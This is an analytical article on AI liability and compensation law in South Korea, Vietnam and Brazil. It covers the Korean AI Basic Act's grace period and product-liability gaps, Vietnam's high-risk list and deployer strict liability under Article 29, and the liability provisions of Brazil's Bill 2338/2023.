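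The ministry could fine the start-up immediately for not telling an employer that its hiring software runs on AI. If the start-up has no risk management plan, the ministry first orders it to comply and gives it a chance to do so. A company that considered only the fine would have no reason to spend more than 30 million won on all five duties. An order to suspend the software could cost it far more, so the ministry's willingness to issue orders matters more than the size of the fine.

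The ministry is withholding both corrective orders and fines during the grace period that began on 22 January 2026, except in grave cases such as deaths or human rights violations. The period could end in January 2027 at the earliest. According to Min, the ministry wanted it to have the same effect as a moratorium on regulation. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, describes a help desk that answers companies' questions in the meantime.

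The grace period limits the ministry's actions, but the duties have applied since January 2026, so a victim could cite a breach from the first year in a civil lawsuit.

### Compensation under older laws

The AI Basic Act has no compensation scheme. None of its article titles, as amended in January, mentions damages or compensation (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Under the ministry's guideline, companies should try to compensate users after an incident. In the hiring example, the user is again the employer, not the applicant.

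Victims rely mainly on the Civil Act and the Product Liability Act. Under Article 750 of the Civil Act, a general fault rule, the victim has to prove fault and a causal link. A missing risk management plan could help to show negligence, but the AI Basic Act does not require courts to presume anything from it. The required records could also help, but a company may discard them after five years, while a victim may have up to ten years to sue.

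The Product Liability Act requires no proof of fault, but it covers only "products", which Article 2 defines as manufactured or processed movable property. Under the Civil Act, such property means physical objects, electricity and other natural forces that people can control. An industrial robot and its installed software fit the definition. A program that a hospital uses through the cloud probably does not, because it is neither a physical object nor a natural force. A court might interpret the definition more broadly, but a victim suing the program's developer cannot count on that. The EU's new directive avoids the problem by naming software as a product.

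How much a victim has to prove can therefore depend on whether the software came inside a machine. Suppose a robot arm in a factory strikes a worker who is standing where the instructions allow. Korean law presumes a defect and a causal link if the worker shows that the harm happened during normal use, that its cause lay within the manufacturer's control, and that such harm does not ordinarily happen without a defect. The manufacturer must then prove another cause. If the manufacturer knew of the defect and failed to act, and the worker is seriously injured, a court can award up to three times the damage.

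The patient with the missed tumour would struggle to prove a claim even if the scan reader counted as a product. Good diagnostic software also misses some tumours, so the patient could not easily show that such harm happens only when there is a defect. The EU's presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove would suit this patient better, because it requires only that a defect be likely.

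Data-protection law offers the rejected applicant more than product liability does. Since March 2024, according to the law firm Hwawoo, people can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation of it. A company that causes damage by breaching the Personal Information Protection Act must pay compensation unless it proves that it was not at fault. Min expects this law to provide most of the meaningful oversight of AI in Korea. But the rights to refuse a decision or ask for an explanation apply only to fully automated decisions, so they help little if a recruiter plays a real part in the rejection.

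The amendments the government has planned so far would not close the gap. In February 2026 the presidential council on AI strategy and the Ministry of Science and ICT published an action plan that calls for changes to the AI Basic Act. Park lists four aims: to protect affected persons instead of users, to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers, to settle how far developers are responsible for later uses, and to improve the transparency rules. These changes could give the applicant rights against the employer, but none concerns compensation or the definition of a product.

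### When an agent or a robot causes the accident

According to 김, Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, argued at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026 that the AI Basic Act says too little about how developers and operating companies should share responsibility for accidents, or how victims obtain redress. Jung was concerned with AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, and with "physical AI", which controls machines such as robots.

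An agent may take dozens of steps within a few seconds, so it can be hard to establish which one went wrong. If an agent performs 40 steps and each is 99% reliable, independently of the others, about one run in three contains an error. If an agent that handles refunds sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the mistake might come from the model, the instructions of the company that set up the service, or a faulty bank connection. Jung wants the law to distinguish the roles of the companies involved and to require records that let investigators reconstruct the accident.

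The Product Liability Act was written for goods that are finished when they leave the factory, but an AI model may work properly when the developer supplies it and become defective later, through further learning or an update. Like the EU's directive, the Act has a development-risk defence, but a manufacturer loses it if it later knew, or could have known, of the defect and did not take proper measures. This rule works reasonably well for a robot whose manufacturer writes all the updates, but less well if the factory using the robot retrains it or another company supplies the model.

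Jung also proposed deciding in advance which of an agent's actions need a person's approval, because a check after the agent has finished may come too late and approving every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. For example, a company might let its agent look up any refund request but require approval for payments above a certain amount. 안 gave similar advice and added that a company cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the AI made a mistake or that another company developed it. A court would probably ask who gave the agent its powers and whether the company had foreseen the danger.

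To help victims, Jung suggested discussing how to connect existing compensation law with insurance. Korea already does this for self-driving cars. The motor insurer pays the injured person first, so they don't have to wait while companies argue about software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer of a defective car. This would be harder to do for AI agents, because cars have registered owners and compulsory insurance, while any small business can quickly start using an agent.

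According to Jung, the government should assess what a rule would cost companies and society, and whether it would reduce the risk, before adopting one.

### Existing laws first

The government had adopted a similar position ten days earlier. On 6 November 2026 the presidential council approved a framework for AI legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Under the framework, if the AI Basic Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, ministries should amend that law or its decrees before proposing a new one. The government intends to clarify existing standards for companies instead of adding duties.

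One reason was that members of the current National Assembly and the government had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Ha Jung-woo, the council's vice-chair, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public (조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*).

The framework allows some new laws, starting with defence and national security, because the AI Basic Act does not cover them. AI data centres may also get their own law. The government will legislate quickly if AI misuse creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle.

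Adding software to the Product Liability Act would fit these principles, since it would change one definition in an existing law. Software companies would probably object that this goes beyond clarifying a standard, because it would expose them to claims they can now dispute. A separate AI liability law would be harder to justify, because the exception for urgent dangers refers to misuse, and a robot that injures a worker because of a bad update has not necessarily been misused.

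## Vietnam: assessment and compensation in one statute

Vietnam's AI law, unlike South Korea's, has its own compensation rule. Under Article 29 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), the deployer must pay compensation if a high-risk system harms someone despite being operated according to the rules. The law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, also requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into use.

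The law has only 35 articles and leaves many details to the Government, which has since supplied some of them. Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, sets out how to classify systems, assess them and report incidents. Decision 33, issued by the Prime Minister's office on 30 June and in force since 15 August, lists the high-risk systems.

### Three tiers and a notification

Article 9 defines high-risk systems as those that can cause significant damage to life, health, rights, the public interest or national security. Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI, such as a sales chatbot that customers take for a person. All other systems are low-risk. Article 7 bans some uses, including systematic deception with simulated people or events that causes serious harm. An earlier draft had a further tier of "unacceptable" systems, according to VietNamNet's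 *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*.

The provider must classify its system before putting it into service. *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, by Nam Dương, reproduces Article 6 of the decree, which makes the provider legally responsible for the accuracy of the classification. A provider that cannot determine the risk level may ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance. Deployers can rely on the provider's classification, but if they change the system in a way that raises the risk, they must work with the provider to reclassify it.

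These duties apply to AI systems, not to AI models on their own (index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*). The developer of a general-purpose model therefore does not have to classify it, but a start-up that builds a product on the model must classify the product. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* warns start-ups that adding an outside model to their product can raise its risk level. The law sets no compute threshold.

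Providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems must also prepare a dossier and notify the ministry before release. This applies even to the sales chatbot's provider, whereas the EU's registration duty covers only systems on its high-risk list. But the ministry does not approve anything at this stage. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that providers declare the information themselves and an online portal automatically issues an identification code. The dossier describes the system's purpose, its users, its main input data and the measures against risk. Providers generally need not disclose source code, model parameters or raw training data.

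A wrong classification will therefore be discovered only if someone checks later. The authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically and monitor medium-risk systems through reports, samples or independent assessments. A provider that wrongly declares its system low-risk avoids both, and inspectors will probably examine it only after an incident or a complaint.

### What the list covers

The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) names 46 systems in six sectors.

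| Sector | Systems | Examples | Systems that need outside certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Self-driving vehicles, traffic signals, air traffic control | 0 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | Automatic decisions on state support for ethnic groups | 4 |
| Education | 3 | Official exam grading, monitoring pupils' gaze or emotions | 0 |
| Healthcare | 2 | Robots that operate on or treat patients | 1 |
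| Banking | 2 | Automatic approval of large loans | 0 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases | 1 |

Twenty-five of the transport entries concern aviation, down to the allocation of boarding gates. The list omits hiring software. It also omits the hospital's scan reader, because both healthcare entries are for robots. The law firm LNT & Partners correctly notes in Conventus Law's *Companies Developing And Using AI In Vietnam* that a hospital with AI diagnostic software may be a deployer, but a deployer has the heavier duties only if its system is high-risk. The health ministry can still set safety conditions for diagnostic software under Article 6.

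Most entries have narrow conditions. A bank's loan model is high-risk only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves the loan, and the amount reaches a threshold set by the State Bank of Vietnam. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that many systems are on the list only if their output decides a matter without meaningful human review. South Korea's guideline takes a similar approach, but in the EU, human review does not remove a system from the high-risk class.

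These conditions give the bank a reason to add a credit officer, because neither the assessment nor the special compensation rule would then apply. Borrowers benefit if the officer studies each application, but if the officer gives only token approval, they lose the law's protection and get very little in return. An inspector could object that such approval is not "independent", but Decision 33 does not define the word.

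Some entries are also hard to reconcile with the law. Article 27 makes officials responsible for reviewing the results of AI systems, but one entry covers systems that approve or reject registrations in ethnic and religious affairs with no review by the competent authority. The provider may assess such a system itself. Another entry covers systems that infer people's ethnicity or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures to them, and these systems need an outside certificate. Public bodies that operate high-risk systems must also publish an impact assessment, with secrets and personal data removed, while private deployers don't have to write one.

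Lawyers describe the effect of the list differently. Tilleke & Gibbins write that only listed systems carry the high-risk duties. Viet An Law's summary of the decree mentions the list but adds that a system is high-risk if it meets one or more general criteria, such as its possible harm or the number of people it affects. Tilleke & Gibbins' reading is more practical for assessment, because the list also determines who must assess each system. For compensation, the patient with the missed tumour could argue that the scan reader is high-risk even if it is not on the list. Article 29 refers to "high-risk" systems, Article 9 defines these by the damage they can do, and a scan reader can damage someone's health. A court would have to decide whether the Prime Minister's list can narrow a right to compensation that the National Assembly created.

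### Who assesses a high-risk system

Article 13 makes a successful conformity assessment a condition of use. The assessment must confirm that the system meets Article 14's requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. These resemble the EU's but are much shorter. The decree adds a little detail. According to Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, data must be representative as far as necessary to limit risks, and the provider must tell the deployer what the system is for, how to operate it safely and which risks the provider has identified.

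For six of the 46 systems, a registered or recognised outside body must carry out the assessment. Providers of the other 40 may assess their own systems or hire such a body. The split does not closely follow the severity of the possible harm. A company that makes software for separating aircraft in flight may assess it alone, while a system that stops someone's benefits on suspicion of fraud needs outside certification. Aviation's own safety checks may explain this, since Viet An Law notes that products containing AI must also meet their sector's technical rules.

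The two healthcare entries overlap. One requires an outside certificate for a robot that treats a patient on a doctor's order without a professional confirming each adjustment. The other allows self-assessment and includes fully autonomous robots that support surgery. The maker of an autonomous surgical robot may therefore be unsure which route applies.

VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) reported in May that nobody knew which organisations were licensed to issue the certificates. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins were still waiting for guidance on how to conduct an assessment. If no certifier is available when the duty begins, the six systems cannot lawfully operate, even if they are safe. Before the decree appeared, Đào, Nguyễn and colleagues had studied the EU's conformity assessment for lessons Vietnam could use (*Cơ chế đánh giá sự phù hợp đối với hệ thống AI*, 2026).

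A significant change to the system requires a new assessment. VCI Legal mentions changes to functions or data sources, and incidents, as triggers. Atsumi & Sakai's *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a change counts only if it may affect the original result. Retraining a surgical robot's blood-vessel recognition would therefore require a new assessment, but translating its menus would not. Start-ups and small companies can get financial support for assessments, as well as free templates and self-assessment tools.

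A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system must be certified by an outside body, the provider also needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Atsumi & Sakai find it unclear whether the decree applies to a company that supplies Vietnamese customers directly from abroad.

### Systems already in use

Under the law, systems in use before 1 March 2026 have 18 months to comply if they are in healthcare, education or finance, and 12 months if they are in other fields. Decision 33 keeps the resulting deadlines of 1 September 2027 and 1 March 2027 but applies them to every listed system that was in use before 15 August 2026.

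Decision 33 also gives listed systems that start operating within six months of that date until 1 March 2027 to comply. An airport can therefore switch on an automatic runway monitor in December 2026 and complete the compliance work later, although Article 13 requires the assessment before use. For now, the duty to assess systems before release has little practical effect. In healthcare, oddly, a surgical robot that went into use on 14 August 2026 has six months longer to comply than one that started two days later.

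During these periods, the authorities can suspend or shut down a system that could cause serious damage. The transition rules postpone "compliance obligations" and do not mention compensation, so a person injured by a listed system today can probably claim compensation under Article 29. The deployer might argue that the article does not apply because a system without an assessment does not yet operate "in accordance with regulations", as the article requires, but it would be strange if giving companies extra time also took away the victim's claim.

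### What each party must do after an incident

Suppose a city's traffic-light software shows green to two crossing streams of cars, and several people are badly hurt. Under Article 12, the developer and the provider must urgently repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The city's traffic centre, as deployer, must record the incident, report it promptly and help with the repair. Users have the same duties as deployers. The authorities can order a suspension, a recall or a new assessment.

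The decree gives the provider 72 hours to file a preliminary report if the incident is urgent or out of control, and five working days otherwise. If nobody can reach the provider, the deployer files the report instead. A report on the results of the repair is due within 15 days of the preliminary one. Earlier drafts were stricter, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

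According to Viet An Law, the time limit for reporting runs from when the company confirms the incident. The company must confirm it as soon as it has enough initial information, without waiting for a full investigation. That leaves some room for delay, because the company judges when it knows enough. A report does not count as an admission of fault or liability, which should make companies more willing to report. This matters most to providers, because a deployer may have to pay under Article 29 even if nobody was at fault.

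### The compensation rule

Article 29 separates damage that follows a breach from damage that occurs despite compliance. Under its first clause, anyone who breaks the AI law and causes damage must pay compensation under ordinary civil law. For example, if the provider of a surgical robot skipped its data checks, an injured patient could sue on that basis.

Under the second clause, the deployer must compensate the victim if a high-risk system causes damage even though it was managed, operated and used according to the rules. Tilleke & Gibbins call this strict liability, although their summary mentions a compliant provider and the statute names the deployer. The victim has to prove only the damage and the causal link, whereas the EU's product-based claim also requires a defect and does not cover purely financial loss. Article 29 does not exclude such loss, so someone who lost money through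 an automatic bank transaction could try to claim it.

The third clause exempts the deployer if the victim intentionally caused all of the damage, or if the damage resulted from force majeure or an emergency, unless another law provides otherwise. A patient's carelessness in ignoring instructions before an operation does not exempt the deployer on the ground of intentional fault. Force majeure is likely to cause more disputes. For example, a power cut during surgery might qualify, although hospitals are expected to have generators.

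Under the fourth clause, a hacker who takes over a system must pay for the damage, and a deployer or provider whose fault let the hacker in is jointly liable. Joint liability is the more useful part for victims, who will seldom find the hacker.

The article is unclear about what happens if only the provider broke the rules. For example, a hospital may have followed every instruction while using a robot with an error that proper testing would have revealed. If "managed, operated and used" describes only the hospital's conduct, the patient can claim from the hospital at once. If it also covers the provider's conduct, the patient has to use the first clause, and the hospital could defend itself by blaming the provider. Patients would then have a harder case when the provider has broken the law than when everyone has obeyed it. Courts can avoid this result by applying the phrase only to the deployer's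 conduct, here the hospital's.

There may also be no deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-commercial use. If a company's driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, the company is the deployer and must pay. But the owner of a private car with the same software is not a deployer, so a pedestrian hit by that car has to rely on other law.

### One billion dong along the chain

If a listed surgical robot cuts a nerve and the patient's loss is 1 billion dong (a little under $40,000), the hospital has to pay the patient the full amount, even if it followed all the rules. After paying, it can try to recover the money from the provider, the developer or others involved.

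Translations of the law differ on whether the hospital, as deployer, has a right to reimbursement without a contract clause. In the translation by the legal database LuatVietnam, the deployer may request a refund "if there is an agreement between the parties", so the hospital would need a clause in its contract. The translation on the government's news portal, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes reimbursement "subject to any agreement between the parties", which could mean the hospital has a right to reimbursement that a contract can limit. The portal marks its translation "for reference only", and an analysis on the legal news site Conventus Law agrees with LuatVietnam's version that the deployer can recover money only if the contract provides for it.

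Suppose the hospital's contract requires the provider to reimburse 80% of any compensation for software failures, up to 600 million dong. A second contract requires the developer of the robot's vision software to refund half of whatever the provider pays. Eighty per cent of the loss would be 800 million dong, but the cap limits the provider's payment to 600 million, and the developer refunds 300 million of that.

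| Situation | Patient receives | Hospital bears | Provider bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts as described | 1,000 million | 400 million | 300 million | 300 million |
| Same contracts, but the provider is bankrupt and pays nothing | 1,000 million | 1,000 million | 0 | 0 |
| No clause on reimbursement, LuatVietnam's wording | 1,000 million | 1,000 million | 0 | 0 |
| No clause on reimbursement, the portal's wording | 1,000 million | Possibly nothing | Up to 1,000 million, shared with the developer | Up to 1,000 million, shared with the provider |

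The patient receives the same amount in every case, as long as the hospital can pay. The law only encourages providers and deployers to take out liability insurance, but it is stricter about trials. Viet An Law reports that companies testing a system under the official trial scheme must have insurance or an equivalent guarantee if the system directly threatens life or health. A hospital that uses the finished product on patients every day does not need either.

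### Defects the deployer cannot see

The rule's main advantage for victims is that they know whom to sue. The patient has dealt with the hospital, while the provider may be a foreign company and the developer a firm the patient has never heard of. Conventus Law compares the rule to product liability and consumer protection, where "the party closest to the harm pays first". The comparison with product liability is only partly right, because that usually starts with the manufacturer, while Vietnam's rule starts with the party using the AI system, in this case the hospital.

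There are good reasons to make deployers pay for some accidents. The hospital decides which patients the robot operates on, how well its surgeons are trained and how often it checks the equipment. Strict liability also gives it a reason to stop using a robot that causes too many injuries. If one operation in 2,000 causes a loss of 1 billion dong, the hospital's expected cost is 500,000 dong per operation. A robot with half the risk would save it 250,000 dong per operation, so the hospital should be willing to pay more for a safer robot, and the provider could profit by making one.

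This works only if the hospital can tell which robot is safer. At 400 operations a year, it will see one such accident every five years on average and learn almost nothing from it. A provider with 50 such customers will see ten a year, has the test results, and can correct the software for all 50 hospitals at once. But under LuatVietnam's wording, a provider that has followed the rules and promised no reimbursement pays nothing for those ten accidents, and its only loss may be some future sales.

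Lawyers recommend dealing with this by contract. Conventus Law stresses indemnities and insurance, and LNT & Partners advise companies to review their contracts with AI providers and customers. That is sensible advice for a large bank or an international airport. Such organisations and state bodies would use most of the systems on the present list, and they can negotiate and usually pay victims. A small private hospital that buys a robot on a foreign manufacturer's standard terms has much less bargaining power and may have to accept a clause that excludes reimbursement.

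The hospital could also recover money by showing that the provider broke the law, but it may lack the evidence. The decree entitles it to information about known risks and safe operation, which helps little with a defect that the provider never identified or chose not to mention. Inspectors can demand logs, training data and technical files to establish who was responsible, and they must publish their conclusions. A hospital or patient could base a claim on those conclusions, but only after an inspection.

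Giving deployers a default right to reimbursement for defects they could not reasonably have discovered would solve most of this problem. The patient could still claim from the hospital, and the final cost would fall on the company best able to prevent the next accident. If the portal's wording is closer to the Vietnamese original, the law may already contain a similar right, though contracts could still remove it.

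### How much depends on later rules

Articles 9 to 14 each leave details to the Government, and Decree 142 and Decision 33 supply many of them. The decree required organisations with systems already in use to submit a transition plan through the ministry's online portal before 30 June 2026. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the portal was not yet open on 5 June and the ministry had not announced any formal alternative. The banking entries depend on thresholds from the State Bank, and other ministries can add requirements for their own sectors.

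The draft law included fines of up to 2% of the previous year's revenue for severe violations. The final text leaves administrative penalties to the Government, so a provider cannot determine from the law alone what it risks by skipping an assessment.

The compensation rule needs fewer additions. Article 29 directs the Government to set penalties but not to explain who compensates whom, so the meaning of "in accordance with regulations" and the right to reimbursement are mostly left to the courts. However, if the list is exhaustive, the Prime Minister can extend strict liability to scan readers or remove it from self-driving taxis by amending an appendix, without a vote in the National Assembly. This makes it easy to keep up with the technology, but it also means that an industry that wants to avoid strict liability has to persuade only the executive.

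## Brazil: a bill built on the rights of affected people

Brazil's Senate passed the country's main AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024. On 1 October 2026, the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, was still discussing it together with 37 attached proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) had reported in July that Congress would not vote on the bill until after the October elections.

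A special committee of the Chamber held twelve public hearings on the bill between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil (2025)). Its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report by 9 June 2026, when the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate, which would have to consider any changes the deputies made. Ribeiro called for a "living law" on AI that month (PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026)), but with his report unfinished, it was unclear how much of the Senate's text he would change.

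### Who has rights and who has duties

The bill gives rights to every person or group that an AI system affects, directly or indirectly. South Korea's Act also defines affected persons, but most of its duties apply between companies and their customers. The text now before the National Congress uses "developer" for the provider and "applicator" for the deployer, which it defines as anyone who uses a system in their own name or for their own benefit. An employer that buys hiring software therefore has its own duties. A bank that builds a loan model for its own use is a developer, because the definition covers companies that build systems to use in services they provide. The bill thus avoids both gaps that critics found in the Korean Act.

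### How the bill classifies systems

Under Article 12, a provider or deployer may carry out a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment of the system's level of risk, before releasing or using a system. The assessment is optional, but the bill treats it as good practice and rewards it, for example with priority in conformity assessment procedures. The authority for the sector can ask a company to make the assessment or to hand over an existing one. If the regulator disagrees with the result, it can reclassify the system after hearing the company, and it can order a full impact assessment. A company that skips the preliminary assessment still has the duties for high-risk AI if its system is on the high-risk list, but it leaves no record of why it thought the system was not high-risk.

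The bill bans systems with excessive risk. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes the version that a Senate committee approved five days before the final vote. Zanatta and Rielli write for Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights organisation that contributed to the original draft and supports the bill. The bans cover systems that induce people to harm themselves or others or that predict crimes from someone's personality or past behaviour, as well as social scoring by public authorities and autonomous weapons. The ban on weapons may achieve little, because Article 1 excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence.

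The bill also bans real-time facial recognition in public places, but police may use it to investigate crimes with a judge's permission, find missing people, catch offenders in the act and carry out arrest warrants. Police carry out arrest warrants so routinely that this exception could justify permanent cameras in a large city. Data Privacy Brasil opposed the bill's provisions on facial recognition throughout 2024.

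The high-risk class covers twelve uses. Most resemble those in the EU's Annex III, including hiring, university admission, access to essential services, border control and the work of judges. The list also includes autonomous vehicles and software that assists medical diagnosis, which the EU covers through its product laws. The scan reader is high-risk if a mistake poses a significant risk to health, even though a radiologist makes the final diagnosis. Hiring software is high-risk if it screens or evaluates candidates, and the list has no exception for software whose results a recruiter reviews.

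Some entries are narrower. Software for student admission is high-risk only if it is a determining factor in the decision, so a university could argue that its software only advises. The list as Zanatta and Rielli give it does not mention credit scoring, which the EU names. A loan model would be high-risk only if a loan counts as an essential private service, and banks would probably dispute that.

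### The power to add new uses

Article 15 lets the authorities specify how the high-risk class applies and add new uses, depending on how likely and how severe the harm is. This power survived pressure to weaken it, which Zanatta and Rielli say may have had the federal government's support. But the committee removed some of the grounds for using it, including risks to the democratic process, political pluralism and the integrity of information. A new Article 77 also leaves rules on AI that moderates or recommends online content to separate legislation where freedom of expression is at stake. A regulator could therefore add software that sets insurance prices, but would have difficulty adding a social network's recommendation system.

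In 2024 senators dropped the idea of a central AI authority and chose a network called the SIA, which the data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate. Existing regulators for health products, aviation, telecommunications, electricity and banking would supervise AI in their own sectors. This makes sense for the scan reader, because the health regulator already knows how to assess diagnostic devices. Hiring software has no obvious sectoral regulator, and the ANPD would have to write the rules for such areas itself. The government has since sent Congress a companion bill to create the SIA, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026).

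### The algorithmic impact assessment

The bill requires a provider or deployer to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before introducing a high-risk system. Companies may choose their own method, but they must at least consider the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The ANPD would set the procedure, and industry may help it define the general criteria. Companies can prepare the assessment together with the impact report that data-protection law already requires.

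Each company's duty depends on its role, and the assessment has to consider the specific context where the system will be introduced. The provider and the employer can each request the information they need from the other, subject to trade secrets, so the seller of hiring software does not have to guess how each customer will use it, as in South Korea. However, the bill leaves the exact extent of each company's duty to later regulation, and until then each may expect the other to do the work.

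The company must publish the conclusions of the assessment, again without trade secrets. In the EU, by contrast, a deployer sends the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to an authority. Publication would let a union or a newspaper compare what an employer promised with what happened to applicants, but outsiders will learn little if the company publishes only a page of general conclusions. A further regulation would determine when the company must also give the whole assessment to the authority for its sector.

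Affected people lost part of their role during the Senate negotiations. An earlier text gave workers the right to take part in preparing impact assessments and contained rules on mass layoffs. The Senate rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed both in November 2024 at the request of the industry confederation CNI. The bill still instructs the authorities to write guidelines with the labour ministry on matters such as training, workplace safety and collective bargaining. Losing the workers' contribution lowers the quality of the assessments, because workers may know about problems that neither the provider nor the personnel department is likely to discover on its own. A warehouse worker may know, for example, that the scanner loses its connection in aisle nine and that the productivity software then records idle time.

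### Explanation, contest and human review

People can use their other rights only after a system is in operation. Anyone affected by an AI system has a right to information about their interactions with it, to privacy, and to protection from unlawful discrimination. For high-risk systems, Article 6 adds the rights to have a decision, recommendation or prediction explained, to contest it and ask for a review, and to have a human review the decision.

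If an employer's software ranks a job applicant too low for an interview, it is debatable whether the applicant has "interacted" with the software. Article 9 helps because it requires companies with high-risk systems to explain how people can exercise their rights, which is hard to do without revealing that they use such a system. The applicant can then ask for a free explanation in simple language. The employer cannot refuse on the grounds that a recruiter made the final choice, because the rights also cover recommendations. The regulator will set deadlines and may allow a simpler procedure for small companies.

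Trade secrets limit the right to an explanation, and the right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the art. Under Article 8, a company does not need human supervision of a high-risk system if this is demonstrably impossible or takes disproportionate effort, provided that it adopts effective alternatives. An employer with 100,000 applicants a year could argue that the effort is disproportionate, since spending five minutes on each would take more than 8,300 hours. This argument would be much less convincing as a reason to refuse individual reviews, because if 2% of the applicants contested their ranking, reviewing their cases at the same pace would take about 167 hours.

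Article 11 allows people to enforce their rights before the authorities or in court, individually or as a group. Collective action matters because many of these harms are small for each person. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, gives the example of a credit system that systematically refuses loans to people of a certain ethnic origin. Each refusal may look minor and be hard to attribute to discrimination, but the total effect is serious. If 3,000 people each lose R$2,000, none of them will pay R$100,000 for an expert alone, but that fee is less than 2% of their combined claim of R$6 million.

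### Liability in the jurists' draft

The bill began as a draft by a committee of jurists, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in 2023. Its liability rules depended on the AI system's risk. The provider or deployer of a high-risk or excessive-risk system would have been strictly liable for the harm it caused. For all other systems, a court would have presumed fault unless the company proved that it had acted properly. Claims by consumers would have stayed under the Consumer Code.

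The Senate replaced this with references to existing law. Under Article 35, consumer claims remain under the Consumer Code, which makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products. Under Article 36, the Civil Code and special laws govern other claims. To decide which form of liability applies, a judge considers the system's autonomy and level of risk, and whether a special regime already exists for the kind of company involved.

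| Person harmed | Jurists' draft | Senate's text |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer, such as a customer injured by a defective household robot | Consumer Code | Consumer Code |
| Non-consumer harmed by a high-risk system, such as a rejected job applicant | Strict liability | Judge decides between strict and fault liability |
| Non-consumer harmed by another system | Presumed fault | Judge decides between strict and fault liability |

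The change therefore matters most to people who are not consumers. A customer with a defective robot has much the same claim under both versions. The rejected applicant would have had to prove only the harm and its cause under the jurists' draft, but may also face a dispute about fault under the Senate's text.

Article 37 partly makes up for this loss. It requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to prove the case, or if the way the AI system works makes proof excessively onerous. The Consumer Code already covers the first situation, but the second is new. The rule is broader than the EU's presumption for difficult cases, because its wording does not require the victim to show that a defect or causal link is likely. Mulholland welcomes the rule but objects that the bill does not define how difficult the proof must be, so victims who can afford technical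 experts may benefit more than those who cannot.

A case in São Paulo shows why the rule could be useful. A professional announcer claimed that a shopkeepers' association had used his voice in an advertisement without permission. The association had made the advertisement with a Microsoft AI tool, and the first judge dismissed the claim because the voice was artificial. In October 2024 an appeal court overturned that ruling and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. As Mulholland points out, such a victim can hardly prove that a model's training data included his recordings. Under Article 37, he could ask the court to make the other side prove that the data did not include them.

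Companies that test systems in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with relaxed rules, remain liable for harm (Article 38). Special liability laws, such as those on medical or environmental harm, also continue to apply (Article 39).

### Who gained from the changes

Mulholland concludes that the Senate's version serves companies that oppose stricter liability, and compares it to laws that appear to regulate an industry but place little burden on it. Under the jurists' draft, a company with a high-risk system knew it would pay for accidents, which gave it a reason to look for risks early. The Senate's version leaves judges to work out the rules case by case, and their decisions may conflict. This uncertainty also hurts companies, because a provider cannot know before launch whether a court will hold it strictly liable.

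The jurists' draft also had weaknesses. A company would have assessed its own risk level, and because a high-risk result could lead to strict liability, it would have had a strong reason to argue for a lower one. Each party would also have been strictly liable only to the extent of its participation in the harm. Suppose an applicant loses R$60,000, and a court attributes 70% of the harm to the software's provider and 30% to the employer. If the provider is bankrupt, the applicant receives only R$18,000 under the draft. Under joint liability, which the general rules allow in some cases, the applicant could claim the full amount from the employer.

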